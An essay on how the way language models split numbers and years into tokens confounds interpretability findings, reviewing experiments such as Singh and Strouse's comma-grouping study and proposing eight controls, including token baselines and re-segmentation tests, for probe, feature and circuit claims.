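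*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested models that turn whole texts into vectors for search and comparison, using numbers of up to four digits written in digits and in words. Most models did slightly better with words, but accuracy was low for both, so splitting digits badly can be only part of the problem for these models. The test covered numbers in general, and its results may not apply to years, which are worded differently ("nineteen ninety-four" rather than "one thousand nine hundred and ninety-four").

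*Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* tested only the models' answers about Japanese dates, so its results cannot show whether a model represents Heisei 6 and 1994 as the same year. The paper recommends probing as a next step.

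## What happens when the same number is cut differently?

Llama 3's tokenizer normally splits 1994 into the tokens 199 and 4, but the number can also be encoded as 19 and 94, which are both in the vocabulary. If a "1990s" feature is active on the usual tokens and inactive on 19 and 94, it was probably responding to the token 199. Changing a number's tokens while keeping the number the same is called re-segmentation. So far, researchers have mostly used it to test models' answers, and much less to test their features.

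### Three ways to change the tokens

| Method | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert separators | 8302080 becomes 8,302,080 | The text and the number of tokens |
| Feed chosen tokens directly | 1994 as 19 / 94 | The model receives a sequence it has rarely or never seen |
| Spell the number out | 1994 becomes "nineteen ninety-four" | Every token, the length, and the kind of text the number usually appears in |

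Separators work with any model, including those that accept only text. Feeding tokens directly leaves the text unchanged, but it requires access to the model's token input and a vocabulary that can split the number in more than one way. Llama 3 can split a four-digit number in seven ways, but Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 can split it in only one because their number tokens are single digits.

Spelling the number out works with any tokenizer, but it changes the input more than the other methods do. A feature that doesn't activate on "nineteen ninety-four" might respond to the token 199, or to years written in digits regardless of how the tokenizer splits them.

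### Adding with the groups aligned

Early experiments varied how numbers were written in the training data. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021), a model trained on ordinary numerals barely learned to add two-digit numbers and got no sums right with five or more digits. Writing the digits separately made it much more accurate. This result doesn't show how a model trained on one kind of split handles another.

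Singh and Strouse tested the effect of different cuts on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which group digits in threes from the left. They asked the models to add numbers with seven to nine digits, showing eight solved examples before each problem. Since OpenAI's interface accepted only text, they used commas to change where the digits were split. The number 8302080 normally becomes 830, 208 and 0, while 8,302,080 puts 8, 302 and 080 in separate tokens. With commas, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

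People often write large numbers with commas, so the commas might have helped simply because the models had seen that format more often. Singh and Strouse tested this by replacing the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs. GPT-3.5 did about as well with hash signs, as in 8#302#080, as it did with commas, although hardly anyone writes numbers that way.

The commas also add tokens, which give the model more computation steps. To check whether this explained the gain in accuracy, Singh and Strouse put separators at the original cuts (830,208,0) and, in another test, added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change restored the accuracy, so the gain seems to come from where the groups begin.

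The errors also depended on the tokens. On a larger set of 1,300 problems, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with both groupings when the answer had as many digits as the longer number. When the answer had more digits than either number, accuracy with the usual grouping fell to 8.25%. Nearly all of these errors had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

Singh and Strouse found this pattern surprising and did not identify its cause, but one of their own examples suggests a reason:

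1. The tokenizer splits 8302080 + 3529456 into 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6.
2. The first tokens add up to 1,182, and a carry from the second pair makes it 1,183.
3. The answer, 11831536, becomes 118, 315 and 36. The first output token takes only 118, so the 3 has to move into the next token.

The fourth digit is therefore the one that comes from the first pair of input tokens but belongs in the second output token. With commas, the answer splits into 11, 831 and 536, and each group after the first corresponds to a pair of input groups.

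GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the examples showed it how to rewrite the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had them.

These results describe models from 2023. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that newer models added very well with or without long reasoning, but without it they still did badly on multiplication and division.

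### Feeding a model unfamiliar tokens

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) bypassed the tokenizer and either split the usual tokens at random into smaller ones or split the text into single characters. They tested instruction-tuned models, which are models trained further on examples of requests and responses. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept on average over 20 benchmarks.

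| Model | Random smaller tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages are weak evidence about numbers, because the experiment split words too. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 81.2% with random splits. Qwen's digits cannot be split further, so the whole drop must come from splitting the words and symbols around the numbers.

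Zheng and colleagues separately tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. They changed only how the digits were grouped, without adding any symbols to the text. Grouping from the right, so that 8492079913 became 8, 492, 079 and 913, raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%, which supports Singh and Strouse's conclusion.

It also complicates their explanation that the groups in the problem should line up with those in the answer. Zheng and colleagues report that models generally write in their usual tokens even when the input is tokenized unusually. So unless Llama put commas in its answers, it would have grouped the answers' digits from the left, and most of the groups would still not have lined up. Right-aligned input may therefore help for another reason, perhaps because it makes each token's place value easier to work out.

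### How models rebuild words from pieces

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3.1 8B recognizes a word split into unusual tokens. When they asked it to repeat such words and correct any typos, the base model (before instruction tuning) succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%.

They then showed the models two versions of a word, one misspelled but in its usual tokens and the other correctly spelled but in unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The models were right 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Llama can evidently recover the word but has trouble telling an unusual split from a typing error. A feature that changes after re-segmentation may therefore be responding to an apparent typing error.

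Models may recover the words by assembling tokens into larger units from an internal vocabulary, as two earlier papers argue: *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) and *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2025). According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of this work, models can do this even with unusual sequences of tokens. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues based their argument on the observation that, in early layers, the vector at the last token of a word or name quickly loses information about the individual tokens, which they call "token erasure".

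Numbers may not follow this pattern. Štefánik and colleagues could still recover a number's second-to-last token from the vector at its last token. This makes sense, because a model can represent what "triangle" means without keeping its spelling, but 2024 and 2034 differ only in their digits.

Unusual tokens cause more problems when they appear in the model's own output. Zheng and colleagues found that base models produced garbled text when continuing from single-character tokens. Instruction tuning fixed this, but only when special markers separated the request from the response.

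*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) reports a similar problem with numbers. Sah built a calculator circuit into the weights of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, which normally groups digits in threes. The circuit writes its result into the model's text, and the model continues from it. When the results appeared as single-digit tokens, Granite sometimes misread them. It turned 25, written as 2 and 5, into a final answer of 2.5, and after 84 was written as 8 and 4, it divided 840 rather than 84 by 12. It solved the same problems correctly when 25 and 84 were single tokens. A model that handles unusual tokens correctly in a question may therefore still misread them in its own answer.

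### Counting characters across tokens

Models can also track quantities other than the number of tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The width is measured in characters, but the model receives tokens of varying length.

They took ordinary prose and wrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line. Its features suggest that it proceeds as follows:

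1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens to get the number of characters in the current line.
2. It gets the width from earlier lines and compares it with this count to estimate how many characters are left.
3. It checks whether the next word will fit.

Ten features track the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and neighbouring ranges overlap. Together the features trace a curve that lies mostly in six dimensions of the residual stream. Removing these dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt whose last line had 42 characters, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for 42 with the one for another count, which changed whether Haiku ended the line.

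A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the token count would also give a high score, because both rise along a line. To estimate how well it would do, suppose that tokens average 4.5 characters with a standard deviation of 2.5, and that their lengths are independent. A stretch of 42 characters then contains about 9.3 tokens, and a guess based on the token count would typically be off by

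2.5 × √9.3 ≈ 7.6 characters

A second set of probes, trained to pick out the exact count, had a typical error of about 5 characters. The difference isn't large enough to settle the matter, especially since the token lengths are assumed. The experiment on the 42-character line doesn't settle it either, because the average vector for a longer line comes from lines that also have more tokens.

Haiku's behavior is better evidence that it counts characters rather than tokens. A model that relied on the token count would often break lines in the wrong place, and Haiku rarely does. Haiku also has features for the lengths of individual tokens, which it could use to count characters. Splitting the same line into smaller tokens would test this directly. If Haiku counts characters, the features for 42 characters should stay active.

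### Why do models rank 9.11 above 9.8?

Models that rank 9.11 above 9.8 may be comparing only the last tokens, 11 and 8. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the cause of the same error with 9.11 and 9.9. Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, also blames tokenization and proposes a new tokenizer, but does not test it.

The other, conceptual explanation is that the model treats the numbers as Bible verses or dates. Verse 9:11 comes after 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8, so such a model would put 9.11 after 9.8. Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* describes using Monitor, a tool that displays automatic descriptions of a model's neurons, to investigate the error. In 2024 Transluce, the research group behind Monitor, linked the error to neurons for Bible verses and dates.

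Both explanations could be partly right, since the token 11 might help activate the date neurons. Switching those neurons off could show that they contribute to the error, but not whether the token helped activate them. The next table shows what each explanation predicts in three other tests.

| Change to the question | If the model compares last tokens | If it thinks of dates or verses |
|---|---|---|
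| Feed 9.11 as 9, a point, 1 and 1 | The error should disappear | The error should remain |
| Ask about 9.8 and 9.11 metres | The error should remain | The error should become rarer |
| Write 9.8 as 9.80 | The error should disappear | The error should become rarer |

Adding the zero is the easiest test but the least useful, because both explanations predict an improvement.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) studied the error in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model answered incorrectly when the prompt used the labels "Q:" and "A:", but correctly when a simpler prompt ended in "Answer:". The numbers had the same tokens in both prompts, so the tokens alone cannot produce the error.

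Sandoval also tried four other pairs. In all five, the smaller number has the larger last token, so a model that compared last tokens would get every pair wrong.

| Pair | Could both be dates? | Llama's answer in the "Q:" and "A:" format |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Yes | Wrong |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Yes | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Yes | Right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Yes | Right |
| 7.9 and 7.85 | No | Right |

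The token explanation fails on three pairs. The date explanation fails on two, unless Llama is especially likely to treat 9.11 as a date because of the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Bible verse explanation does no better than the token explanation, because even 7:85 is a real verse, in the Book of Numbers. Five pairs are too few to choose between the explanations, but they are evidence against a general rule of comparing last tokens.

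The evidence is also weaker than it looks. Sandoval reports 1,000 runs for each format, but the model always chose its most likely next token, so repeating one prompt adds almost no information. The paper is also inconsistent about the mechanism, stating in one place that a repair needs all 32 attention heads of a layer and in another that any eight even-numbered heads are enough.

Other studies suggest that models can generally compare numbers. Yuchi and colleagues found that models were 100% accurate when both numbers were in the same notation. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* reports perfect scores on basic comparison tasks for almost all the models it tested. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* found similar patterns in Qwen3 and OLMo 3, despite their different tokenizers. But its numbers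 all had three decimal places, so comparing the last tokens would have ranked the decimals correctly. The study therefore can't explain the error with 9.11.

### Measuring the feature as well as the answer

Even if Llama answers a question about 1994 correctly whether the year is tokenized as 199/4 or 19/94, a given "1990s" feature may have been active only with 199/4. The model could have used other features to reach the answer with 19/94.

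Yuchi and colleagues asked models to compare numbers written in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, and found that the models' answers often didn't match the information in their activations. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear classifier identified the larger number from the activations 94.8% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 55.1% of the time. Magnitude probes trained on one notation also performed poorly on another, although the models compared numbers correctly within each. Correct answers in two formats therefore don't guarantee that the same direction encodes the number in both.

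To find out whether a feature still activates when a number is split differently, researchers have to record its activation under each split. For 1994, they should record it at the last token, which is 4 in one split and 94 in the other.

If the feature is inactive on 19/94, it may track the token 199, or the unusual tokens may have kept the model from recognizing the year. If the feature comes from an SAE, the dictionary may also represent these vectors badly because its training data contained few like them. When Llama still gives 1995 as the following year, it has probably recognized 1994, which makes it more likely that the feature depends on the usual tokens.

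## Which controls should a study of numbers or dates include?

Splitting 1994 into 19 and 94 is a useful test only if researchers know that the model's tokenizer usually splits it into 199 and 4. In a survey by Baeumel and colleagues, only 11 of 120 papers on numerical reasoning reported how their models split numbers. Another 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens but didn't mention the difference, and 20 used only one kind of model.

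Of the 11 papers, three compared models with different tokenization schemes and discussed how this affected the comparison. Four kept to one scheme, two trained their own models, and two mentioned tokenization only as background. So three of the 86 papers known to compare both kinds of model discussed the difference.

The survey covers numerical reasoning in general, not only interpretability. Its criteria favored papers on benchmarks and on ways to improve performance. Baeumel and colleagues also chose papers by words in their titles, such as "math" and "number", so they probably missed most work on dates. Interpretability papers may report tokenization more or less often than the surveyed papers do.

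The eight controls below are a proposal, not an established standard, and are listed roughly in order of the effort they require. Other researchers have recommended most of them separately. The criteria for passing, the use of retokenized numbers to test features, and the minimum set of controls for each type of claim are new suggestions.

### 1. Print the tokens of every example

Two groups of examples can unintentionally differ in their tokens. At the start of a line, GPT-2's tokenizer encodes 2019 as one token and 2024 as at least two. A study that compared past and future years could therefore find a difference that comes only from the number of tokens.

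Researchers can run every complete prompt through the model's own tokenizer and publish the output, along with the model version and the position of each vector they recorded. A study passes this check if readers can see which tokens the model had received by each of those positions, and if the groups being compared have matching token counts or the researchers account for the difference.

Hanna and colleagues chose years that GPT-2 splits into two pairs of digits. Baeumel and colleagues recommend that every paper report the tokenization scheme, just as it reports a model's size and training data.

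A printout of the tokenized inputs can reveal a possible confound, but not whether it affected the result. Outside researchers can't produce this printout for models with secret tokenizers.

### 2. Compare with a baseline that sees only tokens

A probe may succeed because the token at its position, or the number of tokens, reveals most of the answer. To measure this, researchers can fit a second probe to four simple features: the token at that position, the number of tokens in the number, the number's position in the text, and the token's frequency. The main probe passes if it beats this baseline on the same test examples by more than its score varies between repeated splits of the data.

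If *B* is the baseline's R², the share of the remaining variance that the probe explains is

(R² − *B*) / (1 − *B*)

For the years 1950 to 2049, a lookup that predicts the year from its decade alone has an R² of 0.990. A probe with an R² of 0.995 explains only half of the remaining variance.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, recommended a similar comparison for grammar. They estimated how uncertain a word's part of speech remains once a probe has seen the vector from BERT, an early Google language model. They then did the same with a fixed vector for each word that ignores its context. The difference is what they call the gain:

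gain = uncertainty given the word alone − uncertainty given the model's vector

In English, the gain was 0.39 − 0.23 = 0.16 bits, compared with 3.61 bits of initial uncertainty. There was no gain in six of the eleven languages tested.

A probe for numbers should be compared with a baseline given only the token at the probe's position. A number's tokens determine its value exactly, so no model could show a gain over a baseline given all of them. If the probe beats the single-token baseline, information from other tokens has reached that position, but the model may still hold the tokens separately rather than combining them into a quantity.

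### 3. Hold out whole tokens and ranges

Llama 3 encodes 347 as a single token, so a probe can memorize the value that goes with it. Testing the probe only on tokens absent from its training data prevents this memorization from raising its test score.

When studying years in Llama 3, researchers can leave out whole decades, since each decade has its own first token. Gemma 2, however, has only ten number tokens, so leaving out the token 7 would remove 35% of all four-digit numbers. Researchers could instead leave out numbers with a particular digit in one place, such as a 7 in the tens place.

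Researchers should also leave a long range of years out of the training data, because a probe might rely on a separate yes-or-no feature for each period. If they train the probe on 1950 to 1999 and test it on 2000 to 2049, a probe that always guesses 1999 has an average error of 25.5 years. The probe passes if its error is clearly smaller than that. Gurnee and Tegmark did something similar when they left out a whole century of historical figures, and Štefánik and colleagues used different numbers for training and testing.

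A probe's success on held-out numbers doesn't prove that the model computed anything from context. The tokens 198 and 199 occur in similar texts, so their embeddings may be similar before the first layer. Running the same test on the embeddings shows how much of the success comes from this similarity. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a probe trained on a narrow range can extrapolate badly even when the model represents numbers in an orderly way.

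### 4. Use natural text as well as templates

Researchers often use templates, fixed sentences in which only the number changes. A finding may then depend on the template, for instance because the number always appears in the same position or follows the same word. *Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes models, warns that explanations can look convincing when researchers test them only on the kind of data that produced them.

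A study should collect real passages that contain the same numbers as its templates, train probes on each set, and test them on the other. The probes pass if they lose little accuracy in both directions. Štefánik and colleagues recommend training on natural text because their template-trained probes transferred poorly. They used nearly 700,000 passages, but their collection of legal dates contained only 50, so the method is much better established for quantities than for dates.

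A study of a feature should test it on passages that use the same token with different meanings, in equal numbers. Suppose 95% of the occurrences of the token 199 in a collection belong to years in the 1990s. A feature that detects only this token would match the label "the 1990s" 95% of the time in a random sample, but only 50% of the time in a sample with equal numbers of years and prices.

Natural text also has a confound that templates avoid, because the surrounding words can reveal the decade. A passage about the Gulf War probably mentions the early 1990s. Researchers can check for this by changing only the year in the passage.

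### 5. Shuffle the labels and test an untrained model

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis still found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a copy of BERT with random parameters. A probe could use the model's vectors to predict, more accurately than chance, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

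A study can check whether a probe is only memorizing a label for each token by using Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns the labels at random. For years in Llama 3, where the first token is the year's first three digits, each first token from 195 to 204 gets a random decade and keeps it throughout the data. Shuffling the labels separately for each example would make the test too easy to pass, because the probe would have no consistent pairs to memorize.

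The second test repeats the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the model, as Heap and colleagues did for SAE features.

The real result should beat every random version. With 20 random versions, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/21, or just under 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that such tests usually take little compute, since shuffling labels requires no new model training.

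Control tasks can also help researchers design a better probe. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the hidden layer of a small neural network probe from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on real labels barely changed, but its accuracy on random labels fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, so the smaller probe was worse at memorizing.

Combining this test with held-out tokens creates a trap. A probe can learn a random label only for tokens it has seen. If *s* is the share of test examples whose tokens appeared in training, the best accuracy it can expect on random labels is

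*s* + (1 − *s*) × chance

When all test tokens are new, *s* is zero and every probe scores at chance on the random labels, no matter how much it has memorized. The shuffled-label test therefore needs its own split, with tokens from the training set in the test set.

Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks penalize memorization, even though knowing a language includes remembering facts about individual words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the researchers moved their probes to an untrained model. This accuracy therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify the word from the model's vector, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize.

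Researchers need the frequency baseline as well as an untrained model. Fu and colleagues produced periodic peaks from token frequencies alone. An untrained model has not learned those frequencies, so a trained model could show such peaks and beat the untrained one without understanding numbers.

### 6. Re-cut the same values

Singh and Strouse, as well as Zheng and colleagues, changed how numbers were split into tokens to test the effect on models' answers. The same method can show whether a "1990s" feature depends on the token "199".

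Because 19/94 is an unusual input, researchers should compare it with another unusual input, such as 1894 cut into 18 and 94. If *a* is the feature's activation, the share of the normal contrast that survives is

*r* = [*a*(19/94) − *a*(18/94)] / [*a*(199/4) − *a*(189/4)]

The last token is the same within each pair, so it can't produce the difference. An *r* near 1 means the feature distinguishes the two years as well as it usually does, and an *r* near 0 means it depends on the usual tokens. To pass, the feature should have an average *r* well above zero over many years, with the threshold fixed in advance. It should also stay inactive on 1954 split into 19 and 54, since otherwise it may only be detecting the 19.

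Researchers should count only cases in which the model can still name the following year. Even then, other features may represent the decade when the feature under study is inactive. Studies of models that tokenize each digit separately, such as Gemma 2, need separators or numbers written as words.

### 7. Repeat the study with another tokenizer

A finding can pass every test so far and still hold only for models that split numbers in one way. The eight models that Štefánik and colleagues compared all have a token for each number from 0 to 999, so their agreement does not rule this out.

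Comparing Llama 3 with Gemma 2 would test another tokenization scheme, but these models differ in much more than their tokenizers, and such differences can change results substantially. When Fu and colleagues changed only the training algorithm, their score for reading a number's last digit from the embeddings fell from 85.4 to 72.1 (measured as κ, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect).

Researchers can now avoid most of this problem. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides 14 models of about a billion parameters each that differ only in their tokenizers. Where two vocabularies share a token, both models start with the same random embedding for it. The tokenizers include those of GPT-2, which merges digits irregularly, Llama 3.2, which groups them in threes, and Gemma 2, which splits them individually. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language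 Model Performance* (2026) describes similarly matched models with about 130 million and 350 million parameters.

The 14 models are not perfectly matched, because each trained on about 100 billion tokens and a token covers more text in some vocabularies than in others. The model with Gemma 2's tokenizer trained on 471 gigabytes of text, while one with a less compact tokenizer trained on 278. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four models on equal amounts of text to check their results.

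A finding passes if it appears under at least two tokenization schemes and exceeds the token baseline for each. The neurons involved can differ between schemes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend looking for what stays the same across models, and cite evidence that a circuit can keep its overall method while its components change.

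A negative result from these small models is informative only if they can do the task. If a model cannot add three-digit numbers, we can't infer anything about its tokenizer from the absence of an addition circuit.

### 8. Predict the exact result of an intervention

A probe that passes every test may still read information that the model never uses. An intervention can show that the model uses the information, but Hu and colleagues point out that several explanations of what a component does may predict the same effect. They recommend working out in advance what should change and what should stay the same under each explanation.

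With numbers, the predictions can be exact. Suppose a model correctly answers 382 + 105 with 487, and researchers want to know whether it represents 382 by its digits or by its size. They can try two edits:

- **Digit edit:** turn the circle for the tens digit by half a turn, which changes 8 to 3. The model should then add 332 and 105 and answer 437.
- **Value edit:** move the vector along the direction for size by the equivalent of 50. The model should then add 432 and 105 and answer 537.

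An account passes if its edit produces the predicted answer much more often than random edits of the same size do. Counting any change in the expected direction, as Zhu and colleagues did for their value edits, is too lenient. Levy and Geva were stricter and counted how often their digit edits produced exactly the intended number.

These tests also have limits, because later parts of the model may compensate for an edit and hide its effect, or the edit may disrupt something else. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches, which stop singing when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region. The birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region, so the sudden loss probably reflects disruption elsewhere in the brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that two incompatible explanations can both score highly when researchers test them by swapping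 activations. A high success rate is therefore most convincing when the rival explanation predicted a different numerical answer from the model.

### Which claims need which controls?

Few studies could run all eight controls, and not every claim needs them. The table gives a minimum set for four common types.

| Type of claim | Example | Minimum set |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | This feature represents the 1990s | Printed tokens, token baseline, natural text, re-cut values |
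| Probe | The year can be read from this vector | Printed tokens, token baseline, held-out tokens and ranges, natural text, shuffled labels and untrained model |
| Geometry | Number embeddings form a circle | Printed tokens, token baseline, held-out tokens, shuffled labels and untrained model |
| Circuit | These neurons compute the tens digit | Printed tokens, held-out numbers, exact intervention |

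For a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, the token baseline is a detector for the token that most activates the feature. The feature should match its label better than this detector does. A shuffled-label control matters less here because the SAE is never trained on the label.

A probe claim doesn't require re-cut values if it is only about what a probe can read from the model's usual inputs. The geometry row omits natural text because input embeddings don't depend on context, but studies of geometry in later layers should include natural text.

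A study should also include an exact intervention if it claims that a model uses a feature, a probe's direction or a circle, and a second tokenizer if it generalizes from one model to language models in general.

### Can a real mechanism fail these tests?

Strict baselines can reject genuine representations. Suppose a model has a true timeline from 1950 to 2049 with a typical error of three years. A probe that read it perfectly would have an R² of

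1 − 3²/833.25 = 0.989

This is slightly worse than the 0.990 that a probe gets by looking up the decade, so failing to beat the token baseline doesn't rule out a timeline. Held-out decades would be a fairer test, because the lookup has no entry for them, while a timeline should still give a good estimate.

A mechanism can also fail to appear under a different tokenization because the original tokenizer helped create it. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on addition consistently developed readable periodic codes when the numbers had up to nine digits and could take several tokens, but not when every number was a single token. Requiring every finding to hold in both cases would rule out these codes, even though they suit the calculation needed for multi-token addition.

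A study should use different controls for different questions. An exact intervention tests whether a mechanism is real in one model, and a second tokenizer tests how widely it applies. If a mechanism passes the first test but fails the second, the finding still holds, but its description should name the tokenization scheme. If a "1990s" feature also responds to prices and stops responding to 1994 when the year is split into different tokens, researchers should relabel it as a token detector, even if the model relies on it.

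Researchers who are still looking for ideas can reasonably postpone most of this work, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory studies from its statistical requirements. Printing the tokens is still worthwhile, since it takes minutes and may show that the pattern isn't worth pursuing.

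## How would one feature be checked, and how could the overall share be measured?

Suppose a model splits 2024 into the tokens 202 and 4, and a dictionary for that model contains a feature labeled "recent years". A researcher can use four groups of text to test whether the feature responds to recent years or to the token 202. The activations in this example are invented.

| Group | Examples | Mean activation |
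|---|---|---|
| Token and meaning | "the election of 2024" | 8.0 |
| Token only | "a crate of 202 apples", "a voyage of 20245 km" | 6.4 |
| Meaning only | "the class of '24", "the summer of twenty twenty-four" | 0.9 |
| Neither | "a crate of 731 apples", "the election of 1874" | 0.1 |

The activation for each text is the feature's highest value on any token of the number. The words before the number must make clear whether it is a year, because the vector at the token "202" cannot depend on later tokens.

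Two more kinds of example make the test more reliable. The token-only group should include phrases like "a crate of 2024 apples", where the number has the same two tokens as the year. Without them, a feature that detects 202 followed by 4 would appear to recognize years. The meaning-only group should include years like 2019, which splits into 201 and 9, because otherwise a feature for recent years written in digits would appear to depend on the token 202.

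Checking only the number of tokens would not be enough, because a token detector responds to which token is present. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compared the features active on Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic letters, and found that differences in token count hardly predicted how much the features overlapped (a correlation of 0.055). That is evidence against an effect of token count, but it does not rule out token detectors.

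### Calculating the effects

Let *B* be the mean activation when both token and meaning are present, *T* for the token only, *M* for the meaning only and *N* for neither. Then

token effect = [(*B* − *M*) + (*T* − *N*)]/2 = (7.1 + 6.3)/2 = 6.7

meaning effect = [(*B* − *T*) + (*M* − *N*)]/2 = (1.6 + 0.8)/2 = 1.2

interaction = (*B* − *M*) − (*T* − *N*) = 7.1 − 6.3 = 0.8

The interaction measures how much more the token matters when the text is about a recent year. *SameFact* (2026) uses the same formulas to separate the effects that a prompt's framing of a decision and the actions it allows have on which action a language model chooses.

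Suppose each group has 40 texts and activations within a group have a standard deviation of 2.0. The 95% margins of error are then about 0.6 for the two effects and 1.2 for the interaction. The feature does respond slightly more to recent years, but the interaction could be zero. Overall, this feature is a token detector, and "the token 202" would be a better label than "recent years".

Other activations would lead to other verdicts:

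| Verdict | *B* | *T* | *M* | *N* | Token effect | Meaning effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token detector | 8.0 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Recent years | 8.0 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Recent years, only with the token | 8.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

In the last row, neither the token nor the meaning activates the feature much alone, but their average effects are nearly equal, which could suggest that each activates it about half as strongly as both together. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses a similar design to separate whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. It shows algebraically that the interaction cancels out of both averages, so researchers have to report the interaction separately.

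A feature like the one in the last row carries information about years, so it would be wrong to call it a token detector. An accurate label would be "years from 2020 to 2029, written in digits". The dictionary may have other features for the same years written in words, or the model may not connect the two forms well. Yuchi and colleagues found that models compared numbers in different notations only slightly better than chance, so a feature's weak response to the meaning alone can reflect a weakness of the model.

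### A rule for the verdict

To classify hundreds of features, researchers need a rule that they fix before seeing the results. One option is to express the two middle groups as shares of the full response:

*t* = (*T* − *N*)/(*B* − *N*) and *m* = (*M* − *N*)/(*B* − *N*)

A feature counts as a token detector if *t* is at least 0.5 and *m* is below 0.5, and as a concept feature if *m* is at least 0.5 and *t* is below 0.5. If both are below 0.5, the feature responds only when the token and the meaning occur together. If both are at least 0.5, it responds to either. The invented feature has *t* = 0.80 and *m* = 0.10, so it counts as a token detector.

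The threshold can greatly change the measured share. Ma and colleagues, who inserted tokens into non-reasoning text, measured each feature's response with Cohen's *d*, the rise in mean activation divided by the standard deviation. In the 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset in their main results, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect (*d* of at least 0.8). The range of 45% to 90% mentioned earlier also includes features with smaller effects (*d* of at least 0.2).

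Cohen's *d* also doesn't show whether a token activates a feature as strongly as the concept does. If a feature's activation rises from 0 to 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, *d* is 1, even if the feature reaches 8.0 on real examples of the concept. The shares *t* and *m* avoid this problem.

A threshold of 0.5 for *m* leaves room for good concept features that miss some rewordings. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, selected features in Gemma 3 27B that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which suggests they track meaning. Depending on the layer, these features missed 7% to 15% of English paraphrases and 21% to 30% of the same sentences in Serbian.

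### What similar tests have found

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), is the closest precedent on years. They treated each label as a set of phrases, so that "years between 2000 and 2003" includes "2001" and "the year before 2002", and checked whether a neuron responded to all of those phrases and nothing else. They tested 300 labels, drawn at random from about 1,700 that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored at 0.8 or higher. On average, only 64% of the phrases that fit a label activated its neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fit the label. One neuron labeled "years, specifically four-digit years" responded to 1959 but not to 2003, and also responded in a sentence about revamping a website.

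Like the SAE labels discussed earlier, these labels could score well even when wrong, because random passages seldom expose an error. GPT-4's score used only five random passages. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron labeled "2000 and 2001" that responds only to 2000. If one passage in a thousand contains 2001, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five will contain it.

The design most like the four groups comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who studied reasoning features in Qwen3.5 9B in *Beyond Token Scale*. They chose a feature for each kind of reasoning, fixed its activation cutoff, and only then created versions of new passages that kept the reasoning without its typical words, and others that used the words with no reasoning. For backtracking, where someone revises a plan, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" shows the reasoning without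 the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" only contains the word. Unrelated web text served as the fourth group.

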